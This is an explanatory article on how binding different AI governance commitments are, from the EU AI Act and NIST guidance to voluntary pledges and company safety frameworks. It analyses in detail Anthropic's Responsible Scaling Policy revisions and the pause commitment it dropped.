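# How binding are AI governance commitments? Statutes, guidance, professional codes, pledges and company safety policies compared

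## What makes a commitment more or less binding

AI governance commitments are written rules and promises about how companies should build, test and release artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Legislatures pass some of them, while public agencies, engineering bodies and groups of companies write others. The leading AI developers have also published rules for themselves. Many of these texts cover the same measures, such as checking new models for dangerous abilities, keeping records, reporting serious incidents and holding back releases that look too risky. But the consequences of ignoring them vary widely. Sometimes a regulator can fine the company, while in other cases it faces only criticism.

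Lawyers usually sort such texts into hard law and soft law. Hard law consists of legally binding rules, such as statutes and regulations, backed by a body that can apply them. Soft law consists of rules or commitments that are meant to shape conduct but that no one can directly enforce at law. Most AI governance has been soft law. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by two researchers at Arizona State University, describes a database of 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019. About 30% of them publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. Legislatures have been active since then, but newer work has found a similar pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined each provision in the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer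 of the most advanced models, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

### Five kinds of text

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. The best-known AI statute is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

Strictly, agency guidance is a public agency's statement of how it interprets the law or plans to use its discretion, issued without the procedure for binding rules. People also use "guidance" for official advice more generally. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is guidance in this looser sense, because it offers organisations a voluntary method for managing AI risks and does not interpret a statute.

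A professional code addresses practitioners as individuals. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, has a code of ethics for its members, and Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, point to the IEEE's standards on the ethics of generative models and of machines that imitate empathy. How binding a code is depends on how it is enforced. Lawyers and doctors must register to practise, and Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that registration lets the state bar those who violate professional standards from practising. She finds no registration regime specific to AI in the United States.

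A voluntary pledge is a public promise that the law does not require a company to make. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed one at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

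The last kind is the company safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the frameworks that twelve developers published after companies made voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It observed that legislation now uses such frameworks as a point of reference.

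### Enforceability and interpretive weight

"Binding" covers several distinct properties. Normative force is the degree to which a text imposes a duty on its addressee, rather than giving advice or stating an intention. Enforceability is whether someone can compel compliance or impose a consequence for breach. Interpretive weight is how much a text counts when a court, a regulator or a company decides what some other duty requires. A text with little enforceability can still have substantial interpretive weight, and negligence law is the clearest evidence of this.

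Someone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care may have to pay damages. No statute lists what reasonable care requires of developers of large AI models, so courts have to decide, and US courts rely heavily on industry standards and established practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary documents therefore help set the legal standard for AI developers. The paper starts from NIST's framework, which earlier voluntary company commitments named as a forum for developing shared standards, and concludes that accepted practice includes thorough records of safety testing and a plan for halting work on an unacceptably risky system. Many leading developers appeared to have no such plan. By the paper's reasoning, this could breach their duty of care, even though nobody could have sued them for ignoring the framework alone.

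A voluntary standard can carry legal weight as evidence of negligence. Under one common formula, a developer is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L the size of the loss and B the burden of the precaution that would have prevented it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out this formula, notes that scholars dispute it, and reports that industry standards are already emerging for risk analysis, third-party audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A published standard is evidence on both sides of the inequality. With the standard in print, a developer can hardly claim that nobody foresaw the harm, and if competitors already run the recommended test, the burden of running it cannot be very large.

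Compliance with common practice is useful evidence for a developer, but it doesn't guarantee a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 American case in which tugboats without working radio receivers missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court found the tugs at fault even though tug owners did not generally fit radios. All this is still a prediction about AI cases based on general tort law, and a judge could give a voluntary text less weight than predicted.

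The opposite case is a statute that nobody can yet enforce, or that nobody does enforce. Amendments in 2026 postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group of uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those dates, no authority can penalise a company for failing to meet them. The text can still have influence in the meantime. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) uses the Act's article on human oversight as a model for designing safe interruption, while warning that not every provision is enforceable yet for every application. A postponed duty is a mild example, since it is due to become enforceable on a known date. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, gives the stronger example of constitutional law, where many rules have little prospect of enforcement by any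 court but nobody calls them soft law for that reason.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Scholars of international relations had to deal with the same mixture of treaties, declarations and half-promises well before AI developers began writing theirs. The scheme that many of them use comes from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, who split the "legalization" of a rule into three dimensions:

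- Obligation: the rule legally binds the actor, so that others can judge its conduct under the general rules and procedures of the law.
- Precision: the rule defines unambiguously the conduct that it requires, authorises or forbids.
- Delegation: third parties have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rule, to resolve disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation are all matters of degree, and each can vary without the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gave almost no authority to third parties. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, on security in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. Abbott and colleagues ranked the possible combinations, giving most weight to obligation, then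 delegation, then precision, but they warned against taking the ranking as a strict order.

Precision comes last because a vague rule can still be hard law if a court has the authority to fill it in. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and judges have spent more than a century deciding what that means. Without such a court, the people the rule is meant to govern mostly interpret it themselves. For example, a company may promise to release only models with acceptable risk and then decide alone what is acceptable. Vagueness therefore weakens a commitment much more when delegation is low.

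Among the rules that Schwab and colleagues mapped, three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, the class of models at issue. Careful definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where they have the least effect. Delegation is also limited, because almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds.

Obligation also varies in strength within a formally binding text. Drafters can soften a duty through their choice of verb, conditions or an escape clause. The 1963 test ban treaty, for example, lets a state withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. An instrument's form can also mislead. Executive Order 14409, which the US government issued in June 2026, looks like a command and sets up a federal review of unreleased AI models. But companies submit models only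 if they wish to, and the order rules out any mandatory licence, as Liu (2026) explains in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization, because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legalization improves compliance. They also left out how demanding a rule is; a binding statute may require much less than a voluntary pledge. Their scheme has no separate dimension for interpretive weight, which is a real limitation for AI because voluntary standards may strongly affect the outcome of a negligence case.

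### Difference of kind or difference of degree

Many lawyers reject the idea of a continuum from soft to hard law. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) quotes Prosper Weil, who wrote that non-binding obligations "are simply not law at all". In its survey of the dispute, *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) reports Jan Klabbers's view that law cannot be "more or less binding". Raustiala grants that agreements vary by degree in how much they demand and how closely anyone monitors them, but he treats legality as a separate category, citing David Hume's remark that half rights and half obligations are absurd in law, however natural they seem in ordinary life. On this view, a commitment's effectiveness does not determine whether it is law.

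The critics also worry about practical effects. Weil feared that a sliding scale of bindingness would destabilise the legal system, and Klabbers feared that officials would use soft instruments to disguise their exercise of power over citizens. The phrase "morally binding" is a fair example of the problem they see, because it makes a text that creates no legal duty sound like law.

One reply is that if "soft law" is a contradiction in terms, then so is "international law". In *Treaties and Soft Law Stories, A Reply to Raustiala*, a 2008 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Andrew Guzman pointed out that international law does not bind states in anything like the way domestic law binds people. This reply works well for treaties but much less well for AI companies. They operate under domestic law, and courts can order them to pay, so it is usually possible to tell whether they have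 a legal duty.

Guzman and Meyer argue, more usefully here, that non-binding texts have legal consequences when people use them to interpret binding ones. American courts routinely consult congressional committee reports to work out what a statute means, although the reports are not law. Klabbers could accept this without giving up his position, because the statute is still fully binding even when a report affects what it requires.

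The dispute seems to have roughly settled on treating the existence of a legal duty as a yes-or-no question, even if the answer is sometimes hard to find, and its effect on a company's legal position as a matter of degree. Abbott and colleagues themselves wrote that legal obligations are "different in kind" from obligations of morality alone. The size of the effect depends on how exact the duty is, who may apply it and how much it affects the way other duties are read.

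The critics are also right that the label matters to negotiators. *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008) stresses that governments take great care to signal which agreements are legally binding. One reason is that a binding treaty may need legislative approval. Guzman and Meyer offer further reasons for choosing a non-binding agreement. Breaking a treaty damages the violator's reputation and may provoke retaliation, and these losses bring the other side no matching gain, so the parties may prefer a promise whose breach would do less harm. They may also doubt that the current rule will suit future circumstances and want one that is easier to change. The theory is about states, but the second motive readily applies to a company that does not know which tests its next model will need.

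### One duty written five ways

The following example is invented. Take the duty to test a new model for hacking ability before release. The choice of duty is realistic: outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped places a binding duty to evaluate models on their developers. Suppose that five different writers adopt it:

- A legislature enacts: "A developer shall test each new model for hacking ability before release."
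- An agency that enforces an existing law on reasonable security announces: "We read this law as calling for a test of hacking ability before release."
- An engineering association adds to its code: "Members shall not approve the release of a model without a test of its hacking ability."
- Six companies declare at a summit: "We commit to test each new model for hacking ability before release."
- One company writes in its safety framework: "We will test each new model for hacking ability before release."

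The table covers a simple case in which the statute is in force and has a regulator to enforce it, no other law refers to the remaining four texts, no contract repeats them, and nobody claims the companies misled the public. Some entries would be different in real legal systems.

| Text | Whom does it bind? | Who can change it? | Who can demand compliance? | What follows a breach? | What weight does it have in reading other duties? |
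|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every developer within its scope | The legislature | The regulator, and private parties if the statute lets them sue | A fine, or an order to stop the release | High: courts would probably treat the test as the least that care requires |
| Agency guidance | No developer; the law behind it does bind | The agency, without the procedure for binding rules | No one, for the guidance itself; the agency can enforce the law behind it | Nothing directly, but a greater risk of action under that law | Often considerable, though a court may reject the agency's reading |
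| Professional code | Members of the association, but not their employers | The association | The association's disciplinary body | A reprimand or expulsion | Moderate: evidence of what a careful engineer does |
| Voluntary pledge | The six companies, as a matter of honour | The six together; any one can walk away | No one at law; the other signatories and the public can press | Criticism and lost trust | Some: evidence that the industry knew the risk and thought the test feasible |
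| Company safety framework | The company, by its own choice | The company alone | Its board and managers | Internal correction, and criticism if the breach comes out | Some: evidence of what this company considered careful |

The texts use nearly the same wording, so they differ little in precision. They differ in obligation and delegation, which becomes clear when someone disputes a term. Suppose a developer lets its own staff use an untested model for three months and argues that internal use is not "release". A court would settle the point under the statute, whereas under the safety framework the company would settle it and could change the wording if it disliked the answer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this criticism of real company policies, noting that developers revise them unilaterally and that no outside mechanism takes over if a company's internal safety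 governance fails.

The order in the last column differs from the order in the enforcement columns. An injured customer suing for negligence could cite all five texts in court, although the statute is the only one she might have been able to enforce. The pledge might help her more than the safety framework, because an agreement among six companies is better evidence of industry practice than one company's policy. The defendant would argue that a promise to do better is poor evidence of what reasonable care already requires.

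A commitment can also become more binding without any change to its text. If a legislature required developers to follow their published safety frameworks, outsiders could demand compliance, and a breach would carry a penalty. A provision that attaches a legal consequence to a document that would otherwise have none is called a statutory hook. California's SB 53 contains one for the frameworks of large AI developers.

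An executive can produce a similar effect inside government. NIST published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. Liu reports that in 2016 officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions, and that in 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it. An agency that did badly risked trouble with its technology budget. The framework is still voluntary for private companies that run critical infrastructure.

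## How wording signals force

The five versions of the hacking test had different authors and audiences but almost the same wording. Real texts also differ in wording, and readers who do not know a document's legal status tend to judge how binding it is by its verbs. This works well for some technical standards, whose authors have agreed on what each verb means. It is less reliable for statutes and can be badly misleading for company promises.

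### Documents that define their own verbs

The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the internet's technical standards in documents called RFCs. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the words they use to show how binding each instruction is. MUST and SHALL mark an absolute requirement, and MAY marks something optional. SHOULD lies in between. An engineer may have valid reasons to depart from the instruction, but has to understand and weigh the full implications first. SHOULD is therefore stronger than ordinary advice, because an engineer who ignores it without thinking has gone against the standard, even if the product works.

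Bradner asked authors to use the strong words sparingly, where systems could not otherwise work together or where some behaviour could cause harm. He also noted that the words' force depends on the status of the document they appear in. A MUST in an optional standard is a requirement only for those who adopt it.

Twenty years later, the definitions needed clarifying because readers could not tell whether a lower-case "must" had the special meaning. Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, specified that only the capitalised words have it. He added that plenty of text imposes requirements without using the key words. Counting verbs is therefore an unreliable way to measure a document's strictness.

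The two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), follow a different convention. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), "shall" expresses a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility or capability. The rules forbid using "must" for a requirement, although it is the strongest word in internet standards. They reserve it for constraints from outside the document, and give the example that buildings in Japan must be earthquake-resistant because the country is seismically active. The rules also warn against negative permissions, because "may not" could mean either that something is forbidden or that nobody has to do it.

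Even a carefully defined "should" can be treated as binding in a dispute. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German body that works on workplace safety standards, warned that judges or contract partners might decide that a company knew of a relevant recommendation and had to observe it. They advised standards committees to decide whether they need a requirement and, if not, to consider leaving the passage out.

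### "Shall" in the courts

Legislatures have no shared glossary of this kind, and "shall" has caused them much trouble. Although American law students learn that "shall" is mandatory and "may" is permissive, Garner, who edits the leading US law dictionary, lists five meanings of "shall" in *Shall We Abandon Shall?*: "has a duty to", "should", "may", "will" and "is entitled to". It means "may" in a rule such as "no person shall enter". If it meant "has a duty to", the rule would only mean that nobody is obliged to enter, so courts read it as "no person may enter".

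Judges disagree about whether "shall" is mandatory, sometimes within the same court. The University of Texas' *Should You Use "Shall"?* (2023) quotes the Texas Supreme Court describing the word as mandatory in one case and as often merely directory in another. (A directory provision is an instruction whose neglect does not invalidate officials' later actions.) *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1995, concerned a law on suits against federal employees. Under that law, once the Attorney General certified that an employee had been acting within the scope of the job, the United States "shall be substituted" as defendant. Five justices held that a court could still review the certificate, and they remarked in a footnote that legal writers sometimes use "shall" to mean "should", "will" or even "may". The four dissenters read the word as a "normally uncompromising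 directive". The Court took the stricter view in *Smith v. Spizzirri*, a 2024 arbitration case, repeating an earlier statement that "shall" "creates an obligation impervious to judicial discretion".

A safe generalisation is that "shall" in a statute is mandatory unless the context gives a judge good reason to think otherwise.

Drafters sometimes choose ambiguous wording deliberately. For nearly 70 years, Rule 56 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure provided that a court "shall" grant summary judgment, a decision without trial, when certain conditions are met. In 2007 the rule-makers changed "shall" to "should" in a general style revision (Gensler 2010, *Must, Should, Shall*). Public comments then persuaded them that neither "must" nor "should" fitted the case law on whether a judge can refuse summary judgment when the conditions are met. They restored "shall", according to the official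 note in Crushendo's *Rule 56*, and so left the question to the courts.

Even a clear "shall" may leave nobody able to act on a breach. In a 2003 case about coal miners' benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court said that when a statute sets a deadline for officials but no consequence for missing it, federal courts will not ordinarily impose one. *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) concerned a Colorado law under which police "shall arrest" a person who violates a restraining order, or seek a warrant if an arrest is impractical. According to her complaint, Jessica Gonzales repeatedly asked the police to act after her estranged husband took their three daughters. They did not, and he killed the children. The Court held that, given a long tradition of police discretion, the law had not made enforcement truly mandatory. It added that even a mandatory duty would not necessarily have given Gonzales a personal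 right to enforcement.

*Castle Rock* was about police officers, so a court would have less reason to find discretion in a command addressed to an AI developer. The second half of the ruling applies more readily to developers, because a law can require them to test their models without entitling an injured user to demand the test.

Outside legislation, strong words have even less legal effect on their own. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says that AI companies have a "profound obligation" to behave responsibly and "a duty to make sure their products are safe", but these phrases introduce voluntary commitments. Wording alone cannot create a legal duty, which needs a source such as a statute, a contract or a statutory hook. Similarly, "shall" in an ISO standard only sets a condition for claiming conformity. A firm that makes no such claim has no duty to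 follow the standard unless a contract or law requires it.

### How drafters weaken a promise

Garner calls "will" the ordinary verb of promise in American English. A sentence with "will" in it can still promise very little, depending on what the drafter puts around the verb, and some drafters avoid "will" altogether. Five devices do most of the weakening:

- Verbs of intention, such as "intend to" and "aim to", describe a state of mind. A company that honestly changes its plans has not broken a statement that it intends to run a test, so a critic would have to prove that it never meant to. The White House signatories stated that they intend to follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues come into force, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, report.
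- Qualifiers, such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible", leave someone to judge what is appropriate or feasible, and in a voluntary text that is usually the company. The White House signatories agreed to work with other companies and standards bodies "as appropriate" towards a technical framework for identifying AI-generated content. One meeting might satisfy this, and so might a decision that no meeting was appropriate. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to take "timely measures" against security vulnerabilities, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. California's SB 53, by contrast, gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
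- Conditions on competitors release a company from a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without it. An invented example is "We will delay release unless another developer has already released a comparable model." There is a respectable argument for this, since one company's restraint may achieve little once the same ability is available elsewhere. But the safeguard is then only as strong as the least careful rival's, and an auditor has to decide what is "comparable", probably without access to the rival's tests.
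- Undefined thresholds leave it unclear when a promise applies. The first White House signatories, in July 2023, limited their commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A developer slightly behind the leaders could release model after model without ever triggering them. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. That closed the gap, though "overall more powerful" still had no definition.
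- Reserved rights to amend let a company change a rule that it expects to break. The signatories at Seoul in 2024 noted that their approaches "may evolve". The version history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) describes the policy as a "living document". Neither phrase cancels the promise in force on a given day, and an outsider can check a decision against that day's version if the company keeps old versions public, as Anthropic does.

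Drafters can have honest reasons for using any of these. Nobody yet knows how to test for some of the risks, and a precise rule may turn out to be a poor one. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval between evaluations. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and it responded by extending the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. The precise wording made a trivial lapse visible. If the policy had promised only "regular" evaluations, the company would have had no missed deadline to disclose, but outsiders would have had little to check.

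RFC 2119's definition of SHOULD is a better way to keep flexibility because it permits exceptions but requires people to think them through. An auditor could then at least ask to see the reasoning.

### Four texts from an auditor's point of view

An outside auditor can check whether a commitment has been kept if it names something observable and makes clear what would count as breaking it. The table applies this test to phrases from the White House commitments, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), Anthropic's policy and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

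| Text | Words at issue | What could an outside auditor test? | What would count as a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | Whether the teams exist, and how many staff and how much money they have | Nothing definite; abolishing the teams would come closest |
| Seoul, 2024 | Companies will publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit | Whether the company published one in time | Publishing nothing, or publishing late |
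| Seoul, 2024 | Companies will not develop or deploy a model if they cannot "sufficiently" mitigate its risks | Whether the company followed its own definition of sufficient | Going ahead with a model that failed the company's own test |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | A threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Whether Anthropic assessed its models against the threshold; the pace of progress only roughly | Finding that a model had crossed it and ignoring what the policy prescribes |
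| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers may use a code of practice to show that they meet their duties | Whether the provider follows the code or has other evidence | Failing to meet the duties; declining the code is allowed |

Wang and colleagues had to do this for all the White House commitments. Because the text gave no decidable criteria for fulfilment, they divided its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original. Some vagueness remained. For example, one indicator is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, which is no easier to judge than the commitment itself. Where scorers disagreed, the researchers developed more specific criteria as they went. The resulting test is usable, but a company could fairly object that it never agreed to the criteria the researchers added.

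Some of the White House phrases were much firmer. An auditor could quickly find out whether a company has set up a bounty scheme for people who report flaws in its AI systems, but nobody had the job of checking. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. Their scores measure what companies disclosed about their conduct, not how firmly the commitments were worded, so they cannot show whether firmer wording leads to better behaviour.

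The Seoul text's promise to publish a framework by a fixed date is clear and the easiest to test, but a weak framework would satisfy it. The promise to hold back a dangerous model matters far more, and the UK government gave it prominence in its announcement, but each company sets the threshold that decides when it applies. The document's label is also unhelpful, because the UK government's website files these voluntary pledges under "Guidance".

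Anthropic's numerical threshold still turned out to be ambiguous. Readers pointed out that it could mean doubling either the overall rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Researchers could work twice as fast, for example, without doubling the rate of progress if they had to wait for computing power. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, in April 2026, but the measurement is still difficult. Two months earlier, writing about a threshold for AI research in the previous version of the policy, the company had conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

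Article 55 imposes the firmest duty in the table, although its verb, "may", is the mildest. Zhang and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show equivalent compliance by other means. The "may" applies only to the method of proof. Other parts of the article are vague in much the same way as the Seoul text. For instance, providers must secure their models to an "adequate" level, which is no more precise than "sufficiently". The vagueness matters less here because the provider does not make the final decision on what is adequate.

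## How far a company's own safety policy binds it

A developer can rewrite its own safety policy, but the policy can still affect what the company does. The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company first published in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the policy institute GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

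### If-then commitments

The early RSP consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated capability, stated safeguards had to be in place before training or release continued. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stricter protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

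This form lets a company accept demanding measures in advance without applying them to models that do not need them. It also has to specify what happens if the safeguards are late. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay from April 2026, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

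Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution. It could no longer make a strong case that its models were not dangerous, though it had not established that they were. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic credits the RSP with making it develop them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, agrees, even though he is critical of much in the old version. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a published target gave them a common reason to do it.

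The thresholds worked less well. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not easily argue that the risk was low, but passing was not good evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold therefore required judgement, and the company making that judgement would be worse off if it decided that the model had.

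The promise to pause impressed outsiders, but it also made honest risk assessment harder. As Williams and Freund explain, a company that must pay for expensive safeguards or stop work once it declares a threshold crossed has an incentive not to declare it. Karnofsky has described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

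### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, less responsible developers might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also doubted that one company could meet the higher levels at all, citing a report by RAND, a research organisation, that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

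Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. The table draws on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses development and release | No commitment to pause |
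| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels beyond current capabilities | Set out for the next level only |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher safety level | Recommended to the industry |
| AI that can automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | A promise to pursue the relevant published goals; a "strong argument" on safety is recommended to the industry |
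| Rivals' safeguards | Anthropic starts high and may go lower if rivals lack similar safeguards | Anthropic starts lower and goes higher if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Public reporting | Documents on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promising to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. It weakened the promises that might have forced it to stop, which were about future models.

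Anthropic says that the goals in its published Frontier Safety Roadmap are not "hard commitments" and that it will grade its own progress in public. Some are easy to meet. One was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. Anthropic reported by early April that it had done so, then replaced the goal with more detailed ones. A more demanding goal was for its internal testing to become as good at getting past its weapons classifiers, by 1 January 2027, as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. These bounties pay outsiders to find ways round the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after the company built an automated system and compared it with bounties run between April and September. The goal had a date and a clear measure of success, although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

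The new Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models, and internal ones that it thinks pose significant additional risk, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model is "highly capable" and the company considers the published report significantly redacted. A model counts as highly capable only if it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. None of Anthropic's models required a review when version 3.0 of the policy came out, although the company was already running trials of such reviews.

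Anthropic released three more versions by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI research and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave more power to the trust that helps govern the company, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, so readers don't have to compare texts to find them.

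Anthropic's models may already be close to the threshold for AI research, which concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. METR's measure may differ from the policy's. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP that month. Under version 3.0, the company commits to pursuing Roadmap goals if a model crosses the research threshold, but those goals are non-binding.

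### Clauses about competitors

Even the old RSP made Anthropic's restraint depend partly on what others did. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version, in 2024, widened the exception a lot. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund call this an escape clause and note that it was in a footnote.

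The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception with more conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. But it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. Whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

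OpenAI's clause is stronger than Google DeepMind's because it starts from a standard and requires the company to justify any departure. An outsider can ask for the public acknowledgement and the evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are still better. Google DeepMind has less to justify because its clause makes adoption conditional from the start. With version 3.0, Anthropic moved from an approach like OpenAI's to one like Google DeepMind's, at least for the most demanding safeguards. All three companies judge for themselves whether a rival's safeguards are good enough.

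### Was the pause a promise?

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He saw the first version as an early design for a new kind of document. He thinks rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to measures that later turn out to be wrong. He accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

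Critics who say that Anthropic broke a promise rely heavily on how its employees had described the policy. The April essay recounts an exchange in which someone complained that the RSP did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind Anthropic even if the company was later tempted to abandon it. Other critics say that people made career decisions on this understanding. Hubinger has since answered that he was describing the policy's conditions, not promising that they would never change. Habryka himself says that Karnofsky had always described a weaker commitment.

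If Karnofsky is right, the policy before 2026 only required Anthropic to follow the current version or change it openly. It gave no assurance that the commitment to pause would still be there when a dangerous model arrived, which is the only time anyone would have needed it. On his account, the rewrite took away less than the headlines suggested, because the commitment had been closer to a forecast of the company's behaviour than to a lasting duty. This is awkward for the employees who cited the pause in answer to critics, since that answer was good only if the commitment was going to last.

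If the critics are right, employees' assurances had become part of the promise, and Anthropic owed people more than its right to amend the policy implied. That duty was moral, so nobody could enforce it, and the penalty for breaking it was a loss of trust. The critics also demand less than the word "promise" suggests. The April essay grants that Anthropic technically reserved the right to change course, and its author knows of almost nobody who thinks the company should pause purely because it once said it would. The essay instead asks Anthropic to accept the consequences of having broken its word.

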